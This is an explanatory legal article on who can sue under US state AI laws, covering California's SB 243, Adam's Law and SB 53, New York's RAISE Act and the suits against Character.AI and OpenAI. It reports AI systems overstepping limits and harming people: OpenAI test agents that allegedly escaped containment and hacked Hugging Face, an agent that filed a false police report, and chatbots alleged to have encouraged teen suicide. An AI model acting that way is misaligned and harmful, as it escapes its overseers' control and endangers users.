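# Private lawsuits under AI chatbot laws and public enforcement of frontier-safety laws

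## Who can enforce an AI safety law, and how frontier-safety laws answer

American states regulate artificial intelligence through two groups of statutes that differ in who can sue a violator. The first group covers companion chatbots, AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. California's SB 243, a 2025 law, lets people harmed by a violation sue the company themselves, though Adam's Law narrowed these private suits in September 2026. The second group, the frontier-safety laws, puts duties on developers of the most capable AI models and aims mainly to prevent catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control. California and New York leave enforcement of these laws to the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer.

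### Private suits, public suits and tort law

Suppose a state requires companies that rent out electric scooters to test the brakes every month and publish the results. One company skips the March test. In April the brakes on one of its scooters fail, and the rider breaks a wrist and pays $4,000 in medical bills.

Whether the rider can sue over the skipped test depends on whether the scooter law contains a private right of action, a provision that lets a private person sue over a violation of the law. If it does, the law will also specify what the rider can win. Actual damages are money for the loss that the plaintiff proves, here $4,000. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by statute that the violator owes even if the proven loss is smaller. With statutory damages of $1,000, a rider whose only loss was a torn jacket would still have a reason to call a lawyer.

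A plaintiff must normally also show an injury in fact, meaning a real, personal harm. The rider can show one, but a neighbor who read about the skipped test and now worries about scooters cannot. In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), users complained that Google had switched on its Gemini assistant by default in Gmail and other services, and that Gemini "could have" gleaned sensitive information from their messages. A federal court in California found no concrete harm. According to the legal blog Inside Class Actions, the ruling means plaintiffs must plausibly allege what an AI tool did, not just what it could do. This requirement can make it hard to sue over frontier AI, where most of the worry is about things that have not happened yet.

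Public enforcement means a suit or other action by an attorney general, another public prosecutor or an agency. It doesn't require a victim, so the attorney general could act on the skipped test in March, before anyone fell. A court can then order the company to resume testing and pay a civil penalty. The penalty goes to the public, and the rider with the broken wrist receives none of it.

If the scooter law has no private right of action, the rider can still sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made law that lets people sue for wrongful harm without a special statute. The rider could argue that the company maintained its scooters carelessly. The rider might also have a claim against the scooter's maker under product liability, the part of tort law that holds sellers responsible for defective design or missing warnings. A statute without a private right usually leaves these claims available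 unless the legislature displaces them, and the skipped test may help as evidence of carelessness. But the rider has to persuade a court that the company owed riders a certain level of care, fell short of it and so caused the fall. With a private right, the rider could have relied on the standard set in the statute.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not make false or misleading statements about the risks. The Act defines a catastrophic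 risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

Section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code, which appears in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, makes a large developer liable for a civil penalty if it breaks any of those duties. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The state recovers it "in a civil action brought only by the Attorney General." The word "only" applies to the penalty, and the clause has no general rule on private suits. That gap is unlikely to help a plaintiff, because California courts recognize a private right of action only where the legislature clearly meant to create one, and naming the Attorney General as the only plaintiff suggests that it did not.

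Late amendments to the bill cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. For the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Suppose, for example, a large developer discovers on March 1 that one of its models has escaped its control and injured someone. The Act gives the company 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. The company files its report late, on April 20.

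The agency now knows about the incident, and the attorney general can too, but the injured person may not. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the California Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, so a journalist or a victim's lawyer cannot simply request them. From January 1, 2027, the agency must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, but its information will be anonymized and aggregated, according to the law firm ZwillGen, so a victim could read it without recognizing their own case.

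Only the attorney general can decide to sue under SB 53, and nobody outside the office can force a suit. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of violating the law by breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance" with frontier-safety laws, and that the disputed passage in its safety report was there to clarify ambiguous wording in its framework. Fortune also reported that the state's justice department would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If SB 53 had a private right of action and the group could show an injury, it could have asked a judge to decide who was right.

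If the attorney general sues over the late report and wins, the penalty goes to the state. The injured person has to bring a tort claim, and the report's lateness will rarely help, because it matters only if an earlier warning would have prevented the injury. Otherwise, the claim has to rest on how the developer built, tested or released the model. The legislature wrote in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", a term from negligence law (text at the Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). But the penalty clause contains no general duty of care, so a developer that publishes a weak framework, follows it and reports on time has complied.

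### The exception for whistleblowers

The only private people who can sue under SB 53 are certain employees of the developers, roughly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not adopt rules or contracts that stop these "covered" employees from reporting a danger to public safety or a violation of the Act, and it may not retaliate against them for doing so. Protected reports include those made to the attorney general and federal authorities, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. The bill also covered contractors until the late amendments removed them.

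An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, describes the relief as limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees, so a court can order the company to stop retaliating and to pay the employee's lawyer. The Act provides the employee no damages for the retaliation, and it gives no relief to people hurt by an AI system.

The employee's right to sue under SB 53 helps the attorney general learn of violations. Much of what the law regulates happens inside the company, including whether staff followed the framework, when they discovered an incident, and what a model did in testing. When a developer hides an incident, there is no angry customer to complain. Its own safety staff may be the only other witnesses, and they will keep quiet if they would lose their jobs for speaking up. The right to sue protects them when they report, so it supports public enforcement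 and is not a small private right of action for victims.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, came out of a similar bargain. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she later signed the amendment that became the final text. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Descriptions written before the amendment can be out of date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), which compares the act with SB 53, defined large developers by spending of more than $100 million on computing. The law now defines them by annual revenue above $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) from The Paypers,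 a payments news outlet.

New York's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will evaluate these developers. The attorney general may sue a developer that fails to report as required or makes false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the earlier maximums were $10 million and $30 million, so New York's legislators cut them to a tenth, as California's did with theirs. The Act exempts accredited colleges and universities doing academic research on AI models, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

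Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* states that the Act "does not authorize a private right of action". A legislature can withhold that right by expressly barring it or by not mentioning it. If the statute is silent, a plaintiff can argue that a court should infer the right, though courts are reluctant to do so where the legislature has already chosen a public enforcer. Either way, an injured New Yorker is left with tort law. New York also lacks California's exception for employees. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the final Act has neither whistleblower protections nor the third-party audits found in earlier drafts. The state's attorney general will therefore depend more heavily on what companies choose to report.

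Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. The audits do not change who may sue, but someone outside the company will review its safety practices every year, whether or not an employee comes forward.

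### California's suit against OpenAI

The first large test of public enforcement against a frontier developer came in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena, which his office announced in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

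The cover of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Public nuisance law lets a public official ask a court to end a condition that endangers a whole community. Both laws are far older than modern AI. California courts let plaintiffs use the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices to enforce duties from other statutes. Attorney General Bonta could bring in SB 53 that way, but he did not build the case around it.

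His account of the facts still comes close to it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. He also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies are part of the framework that OpenAI published under SB 53, the alleged failure would violate the Act.

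The remedies are one likely reason the suit leads with older laws. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for a penalty. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident may be another reason. Late amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, and loss of control over a model now counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that exposes data but hurts nobody may not have to be reported at all, which is an odd gap in a law that legislators wrote with runaway AI in mind.

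The case also shows how much public enforcement depends on information. The attorney general has subpoena power, which watchdog groups don't have before they sue, but Bonta still complains that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. He writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These are one side's allegations, and the case has barely begun. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the break-in.

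Private groups sued first. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI over the same break-in (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lays out the three steps of LASST's argument. First, California's computer crime law forbids knowingly accessing another's computers without permission. Second, a state law in force since January 2026 bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Third, the Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue over unlawful business practices if they have been injured themselves.

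That last condition is hard for LASST to meet, since the agents did not hack it. The group claims that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as an injury under the Unfair Competition Law, if the organization spent it on its existing mission and not on preparing the lawsuit. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The computer crime law gives the owner of a hacked computer a direct claim for damages, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told reporters that his group went ahead because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing.

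In November four more groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX together, with Whitmer among their lawyers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, but much of its opening is about catastrophes that the companies' own leaders have predicted. The more a claim relies on future harm, the harder it is to show an injury in fact. Neither private suit asks for damages. The groups want court orders restraining the companies, much as Bonta does.

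## How families can sue under California's chatbot laws

California has two companion-chatbot statutes, and which one a family can use depends on the date of the violation. SB 243 has applied since January 1, 2026. Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, removes SB 243's special protections for children on January 1, 2027, and replaces them with a longer list on July 1, 2027. Unlike SB 53, both statutes let an injured child recover money from the company, but they differ in what the child must prove and how much the child can recover.

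### What SB 243 requires

SB 243 applies to operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, note that the law defines a companion chatbot by what a system can do, so the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as friends or partners. The definition excludes customer-service bots, most stand-alone voice assistants, and video-game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as self-harm.

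The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) sets several duties that protect users of any age. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is artificial. The chatbot may not engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 1, 2027, they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on their protocols and the number of crisis referrals they made.

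Users whom the operator knows to be minors get additional protections. The operator must tell them that the chatbot is AI, even if no one would mistake it for a human. At least every three hours in a continuing conversation, it must remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. If a 14-year-old signs up as an adult, these protections don't apply until the operator learns that the user is a minor.

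### A claim under section 22605

The private right of action is in section 22605 of the Business and Professions Code. California's earlier 2018 bot law had no such right (National Law Review, *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN*, 2026).

A plaintiff must first prove a violation. A missed break reminder is easy to prove, because the chat log will show that the reminder never appeared. A violation of the self-harm protocol requirement is harder to prove. If a chatbot fails once to give a suicidal user a crisis number, the company can reply that it has a protocol, though an imperfect one. The family would have to argue that a company doesn't "maintain" a protocol that fails when someone needs it.

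The plaintiff must then show an injury in fact that happened "as a result of" the violation. Section 22605 sets no minimum size for the injury, so a modest harm can be enough if it is real and personal. Causation will often be harder to prove. A company that fails to publish its protocol breaks the law, but the omission probably hurts nobody. A company that left out break reminders will argue that a teenager absorbed in a conversation would have clicked past them.

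Any "person" who meets these conditions can sue, including an adult. A parent who paid for a child's treatment could argue that the violation injured the parent too.

A successful plaintiff can get an injunction, reasonable attorney's fees and costs, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The fees matter because few lawyers would sue an AI company if their only pay were a share of $1,000.

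SB 243 names no public enforcer and sets no civil penalty. Prosecutors should still be able to pursue violations under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on unlawful practices, because SB 243's remedies add to those in other laws. The attorney general could therefore seek penalties and a court order against an operator with no self-harm protocol.

### How many violations?

Suppose that in June 2026 a 15-year-old girl talks to a companion chatbot for a little over three hours every evening. The operator knows her age and must show her one break reminder each evening, but it shows none, so it misses 30 that month. She sleeps badly, and her parents spend $600 on counseling. A court accepts that the missing reminders caused both.

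If each omission is a violation, the minimum is 30 times $1,000, or $30,000. If the whole month is one violation, the minimum is $1,000. Both sums exceed the $600 the family actually lost, so the family would receive the minimum in either case.

SB 243 has no rule for choosing between these readings. The girl's lawyer would argue that "at least every three hours" suggests a recurring duty. The company's lawyer would argue that "by default" suggests a setting, and that the company made one decision to leave it off. The company could also argue that only the omissions that caused an injury should count, and nobody can say which of the 30 evenings caused hers.

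An early version of Adam's Law, from April 2026, made each failure to notify a child that the chatbot is AI "a discrete violation", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026). The rule was still in the bill in mid-June, when the California Legislature published another analysis, but it isn't in the final text. A company could cite this history to argue that California legislators say so explicitly when they want each missed notice to count as a separate violation. A family could answer that a line deleted from a 2026 bill is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025.

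No court appears to have ruled on a claim under section 22605 yet, and it is unclear whether anyone has filed one. In mid-2026 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups wrote that SB 243 had not been "fully implemented, interpreted, or enforced". Their letter, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), opposed a bill that would have required operators to prevent sexual content outright instead of taking reasonable measures to prevent it. The groups warned that a single bad output could then make a company liable. The committee's staff replied that this, if true, "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors."

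### What families can sue over under Adam's Law

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It protects everyone under 18, whether or not the operator knows their age. An operator must either determine each user's age or give the children's protections to all users.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists the main duties in section 21812(d). Families can sue over paragraphs (1) to (5), which require an operator that admits children to have:

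1. a crisis protocol, which in an imminent emergency means alerting a linked parent or giving the child a direct route to a crisis line;
2. usage reminders and other safeguards suited to the risks that the operator has identified;
3. default settings that only a parent can change, including no push notifications, a limit of one hour per session and two hours per day, and limits on the chatbot's memory of past conversations;
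4. a notice, repeated during long conversations, that the child is dealing with AI;
5. reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of output, such as encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, or discouraging a child from taking a health worry to an adult.

Some of the 14 are much easier to enforce than others. A one-hour limit either works or it doesn't, but to win a lawsuit over excessive flattery, a family has to show that the company's measures were unreasonable, which a single flattering reply won't prove.

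Under Section 21816, a child who suffers "an actual harm" from one of these breaches can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, which California courts usually take to mean distress that an ordinary person could not cope with. Physical harm has no threshold. The section doesn't address cases where the child has died. The estate could probably bring the child's claim, since most claims in California survive the claimant's death, but the parents would need to bring a wrongful-death suit under tort law for their own loss.

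Under Adam's Law, the court can award actual damages, attorney's fees and costs, an injunction or a declaration, and other relief it considers proper. The law sets no minimum award, whereas SB 243 entitles a successful plaintiff to at least $1,000 per violation. A child can sue over a financial loss under Adam's Law only if the loss exceeds $1,000.

Section 21816 also bars private plaintiffs from basing an Unfair Competition Law claim on a breach of Adam's Law. Without that bar, a nonprofit could have used LASST's argument about diverted staff time to sue over a missing audit.

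### The same month under Adam's Law

Move the girl's 30 evenings to September 2027. The three-hour reminder no longer exists, but the operator now owes her usage reminders and repeated notices that she is talking to an AI. Assume that it again misses 30 required reminders. (A three-hour session would also break the one-hour limit, unless a parent had lifted it, but the reminders are enough for the comparison.)

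The $600 her parents spent on counseling is now too small to sue over. Her bad sleep is probably not serious emotional distress, so she has no claim unless a court treats it as physical harm. If the counseling had cost $4,000, she could recover that amount whether the court counted one violation or 30.

It would make a large difference for prosecutors, who can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one.

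| | Each missed reminder counts | The whole month counts once |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243: minimum damages for the girl | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Adam's Law: damages for the girl, if she can sue | her proven loss | her proven loss |
| Adam's Law: maximum penalty, negligent | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| Adam's Law: maximum penalty, intentional | $450,000 | $15,000 |

Penalties are counted "per affected child," so if the same faulty setting reached 10,000 children, even one negligent violation for each would allow penalties of up to $50 million. The text has no rule on whether 30 omissions toward one child count as one violation or 30.

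The penalty goes to the office of the prosecutor who sued or, if the attorney general brought the case, to a state fund for law enforcement.

### Duties that only prosecutors can enforce

Only prosecutors can enforce the rest of Adam's Law. Unlike SB 53, it lets district attorneys and some city and county lawyers sue, not just the attorney general, but only the attorney general can seek an injunction.

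Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess and reduce the risks to children. It must also publish a child safety policy. It may not use children's personal information to target advertising at them, sell data it gathers from them through the chatbot, or use manipulative design to steer them away from safety features. Operators with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also undergo independent audits, with the first due by January 1, 2029, for chatbots already on the market. Smaller operators are exempt until 2032.

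Many of these duties resemble those in SB 53. They cover what a company assesses, documents and publishes, and a missing document rarely injures anyone in a way that a court could trace. An early draft of SB 243 took a different approach, requiring regular third-party audits and covering them with the same private right of action as its other requirements, according to the bill text on LegiPlex. A user could in theory have sued over a skipped audit, but would have struggled to show any harm from it.

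Two of the omissions could hurt families more. Once an operator has alerted a parent, or learned that a child died or was seriously hurt because of the chatbot, Section 21812.5 requires it to keep records of conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. It must keep them for at least three years. Those records may be the family's best evidence. If the operator deletes them, only a prosecutor can sue over that breach, although a court hearing the family's case could still punish the operator under its ordinary rules for destroying evidence.

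The other omission is the duty to determine a user's age. Most provisions of Adam's Law apply only to operators that allow children. If a company officially bans children but checks ages carelessly and lets in a 13-year-old, the family cannot sue over the careless check. To sue under those provisions, the family would have to argue that the company "permits" children by failing to keep them out, and the company would answer that its rules ban them.

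Families will learn little from the audits. The operator sends the attorney general a summary, and the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause but must keep it confidential. The operator also posts a high-level summary for the public on its website. A family already in court could ask the operator for its copy of the full report.

### What changed between spring and September

The private right to sue was much broader in the spring version of the bill. A child who suffered actual harm from any violation, including a bad risk assessment or misuse of data, could sue and ask for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant beyond compensating the victim. The right to sue over any violation and the punitive damages were still in the bill on July 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), but were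 gone by the time the Legislature passed it on August 31.

The amendment that removed punitive damages also removed a more ambitious duty, according to bill summaries published by CalMatters (2026), a California news outlet. An earlier version required operators to ensure that a chatbot "does not pose an unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor". "Covered harm" includes physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy and unlawful discrimination. As in a negligence suit, a family could have sued over a dangerous chatbot without showing that the danger was on a list.

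The summer's cuts affected prosecutors far less than families. The final text doesn't mention the punitive damages that prosecutors could also seek under an earlier version, but it keeps their penalties of $5,000 and $15,000. The California Legislature had already described those penalties as "per affected child" in May.

Families still have a usable claim. The California Senate's *A Victory for Children*, a statement by the bill's authors on its passage, describes "a private right of redress" for violations involving crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections and harmful outputs. These are the duties most closely tied to a child's conversations. Punitive damages also remain possible in a tort suit, because Adam's Law leaves other legal remedies in place. A plaintiff could ask for them under Adam's Law itself as "other relief", but a judge would probably hesitate to award them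 because legislators had struck them out.

### What is left of SB 243

Adam's Law deletes only the part of SB 243 that applied to known minors. It keeps the notice for users who might mistake the chatbot for a human, the self-harm protocol, the warning about suitability, the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention, and section 22605, with its $1,000 minimum in damages. Children can still rely on all of these. If an operator has no self-harm protocol and a child suffers as a result, the family can claim the minimum under SB 243 even if the child's distress is not serious enough for a claim under Adam's Law. The bar on private Unfair Competition Law claims doesn't extend to SB 243.

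From January through June 2027, neither SB 243 nor Adam's Law will require an operator to give a known minor break reminders or to take measures against sexual content. Eichen and Leong write that Adam's Law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and that most of its new duties begin on July 1. The deletion and the age-check requirement have no delayed start, so both take effect in January, but the protections that depend on the age check begin only in July. If the girl in the example had her 30 evenings in April 2027, she would have no claim under either law for the missing reminders. Tort law would still apply, and so would the duties that operators owe every user under SB 243.

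SB 300, the bill the trade groups opposed, would have kept and tightened the deleted duties. The Assembly moved it to the inactive file on August 30, according to GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026), one day before Adam's Law passed.

The deletion may also threaten claims over what companies did in 2026. Under a rule the California Supreme Court applied in *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), a claim that exists only by statute can fail if the legislature repeals the statute before final judgment without expressly saving existing claims. Adam's Law has no such saving clause. A company sued over the June 2026 reminders could argue that the claim ended on January 1, 2027. The girl's family could reply that section 22605 is still in force and that Adam's Law replaced the old duties with stricter ones, but they would be safer if they also brought a tort claim in the same suit.

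## The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

The two best-known chatbot lawsuits rely on tort law and older consumer-protection statutes, not on California's chatbot laws. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is about a Florida boy who died in February 2024, and *Raine v. OpenAI* is about a California boy who died in April 2025. California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026, too late for either family to sue under it.

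### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14, had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, for about ten months. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024. *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her statement to a Senate subcommittee, describes the case as the first US wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a suicide.

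Garcia sued Character Technologies, the app's operator, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. In her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024), she alleged that they had built a defective product, failed to warn parents about it and aimed it at children knowing it was dangerous. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case.

A judge ruling on such a motion assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. Conway's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, May 2025) therefore contains no findings about what the chatbots did to Sewell. She dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida courts typically require physical contact and because the alleged conduct targeted Sewell,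 not his mother. She allowed the claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices to proceed.

Negligence requires a duty of care, and the company argued that it owed Sewell none. Conway found no support for Garcia's theory that the company had a special relationship with him, like a hospital's with a confined patient. But she found a duty on the broader ground that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and were in a position to control that risk.

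Garcia also relied on a Florida criminal statute that prohibits simulating sexual acts online for a viewer under 16. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, a plaintiff can use a defendant's breach of certain safety statutes to show carelessness. Conway let this claim proceed largely because neither side had argued it in much depth. A family could try the same method with a chatbot law, using its standard in a tort suit.

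Google argued that it had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it computing services. A Google spokesperson told reporters that the two companies "are entirely separate", according to the Free Speech Center. But Garcia alleged that Google had built the underlying model and supplied processors that the app could not run without, which could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component. Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge. As evidence of that knowledge, Garcia pointed to warnings from Google's own researchers about an earlier chatbot model, LaMDA. The internet-law scholar Eric Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Google might later prove that the problems its researchers found had been fixed.

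In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle with several families. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the settled cases included suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. Fortune (2026) reported that the filings contained no admission of liability and that the details were undisclosed, so the public does not know how much the companies paid or whether they promised to change the app.

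### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an online encyclopedia entry. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reported. They also say that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving that would help them show that OpenAI could easily have made a safer design.

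The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege that, in the year before Adam died, OpenAI deliberately weakened its rules for conversations about suicide in order to keep users engaged. The amendment changed their allegation from recklessness to intentional misconduct, which strengthens their claim to punitive damages.

OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he violated the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work.

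No jury has heard either account. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped *Raine* with similar suits and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). MLex counted 12 suits, while the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 and reported that one plaintiffs' lawyer objected. Coordination lets the families gather evidence together and have one judge decide common legal questions, but it ties the Raines' schedule to that of the other cases.

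By July the group had grown to about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court it could soon reach 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). As of early December 2026, *Raine* appears to have no verdict, trial date, or ruling on OpenAI's main defenses.

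Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents both Garcia and the Raines, filed three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Some newer cases don't involve suicide. In one, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. SB 243 has no rule on medical advice, so a tort suit is the natural way to bring such a claim.

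### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability appeals to plaintiffs because they don't have to prove that the company was careless, only that its product was defective and caused the harm. But courts generally don't treat ideas and words as products, so a novel isn't considered defective because a reader copies a crime from it.

Conway avoided this problem by treating Character.AI as a product where Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from "ideas or expressions within the app." Garcia could therefore complain that the app didn't check ages, gave users no way to exclude indecent content and had chatbots imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway drew on a Florida case in which Lyft's app had allegedly distracted a driver and led to a pedestrian's injuries. The judge in that case had also separated the app from the information in it.

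Goldman thinks the division is illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without discussing what the app does, and because designing an app is a form of expression. His argument is persuasive for the stuttering, a design choice that consists of words, but much less so for age checks, which can happen before a conversation begins. Goldman also argued that the First Amendment rules out mandatory age checks online, but a month after Conway's order the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornographic websites.

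Another objection is economic. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted by JURIST, argues that strict liability could discourage companies from offering AI systems that do far more good than harm. The worry has some force, but a plaintiff who challenges a design still has to show that something was wrong with it, and a death alone doesn't show that.

Conway applied Florida law, so her order doesn't bind the judge in *Raine*. The California rulings she discussed are mixed on whether social media can be treated as a product. In 2023 a state judge found Facebook closer to a service than a product, while a federal judge let product liability claims proceed over particular social media features. If Schulman sides with OpenAI on this point, the Raines can still sue for negligence.

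A family suing under SB 243 could avoid this dispute. It would instead have to show that the system meets the law's definition of a companion chatbot and that the operator violated one of its duties under the law. The first is easier to show for Character.AI than for ChatGPT.

### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway let the company assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer seller assert its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything.

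Conway only postponed the question of whether chatbot output is speech, though Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders* describes her order as concluding that the output lacks the human intent that speech requires. Goldman says strings of words are obviously speech and the real question is who the speaker is. The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, calls Conway's analysis cursory. The case settled before an appeals court could rule on the question.

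Platform immunity is a separate defense under Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. Garcia tried to preempt this defense by stating in her complaint that Character.AI produces its own content, and Conway's order doesn't address the defense. OpenAI has raised it in *Raine*. The defense looks weak when the company's own model generated the text, but appeals courts have not yet settled whether it covers chatbot output.

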